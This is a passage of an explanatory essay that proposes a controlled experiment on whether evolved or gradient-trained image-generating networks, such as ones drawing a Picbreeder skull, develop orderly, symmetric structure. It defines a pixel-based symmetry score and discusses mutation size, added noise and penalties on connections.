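A better experiment would vary the optimizer, the goal and the penalty for connections independently. Half of the runs would use gradient descent, and the other half would use mutation and selection. Half would aim at the finished skull from the start, while the others would aim at each of its recorded Picbreeder ancestors in turn. Half would include a penalty for connections. Each of the eight combinations would need many random starts. All the networks should start from the same small designs, use the same kinds of neurons and grow on the same schedule, and the researchers should compare only networks that draw the skull equally well. The experiment wouldn't need visitors to choose pictures, because a program can score how closely a picture matches its current target.

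The experiment also needs a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's eye. Suppose that changing one weight changes the brightness at position (x, y) by D(x, y). We can split that change into a part that is the same on both sides and a part that is opposite:

S = [D(x, y) + D(−x, y)] / 2

A = [D(x, y) − D(−x, y)] / 2

symmetry score = sum of S² / (sum of S² + sum of A²)

Both sums run over all the pixels. In the wing example, changing w scores 1 because both wings change together, and changing a scores 0.5 because only one does. Each weight should move far enough to change the picture by the same total amount, and weights that have no effect should not count. This score measures only symmetry, so the apple's separate stem and body would need another measure.

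The researchers also need to vary the size of the mutations. Whitelam and colleagues' proof implies that very small mutations follow the path of gradient descent on average, so the two optimizers should then produce similar networks. Larger mutations would also test how well each network tolerates damage. To put the same pressure on gradient descent, the researchers could add random noise to the weights before calculating each gradient. If the trained networks then became as orderly as the evolved ones, the order would come from tolerance of damage rather than from the lack of a calculated gradient.

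If the trained networks scored near 0.5 under every condition in which the evolved ones scored near 1, including those with noise, the optimizer itself would be responsible for the difference. Existing evidence suggests it is more likely that the scores for both optimizers change with the sequence of targets and the penalty on connections.
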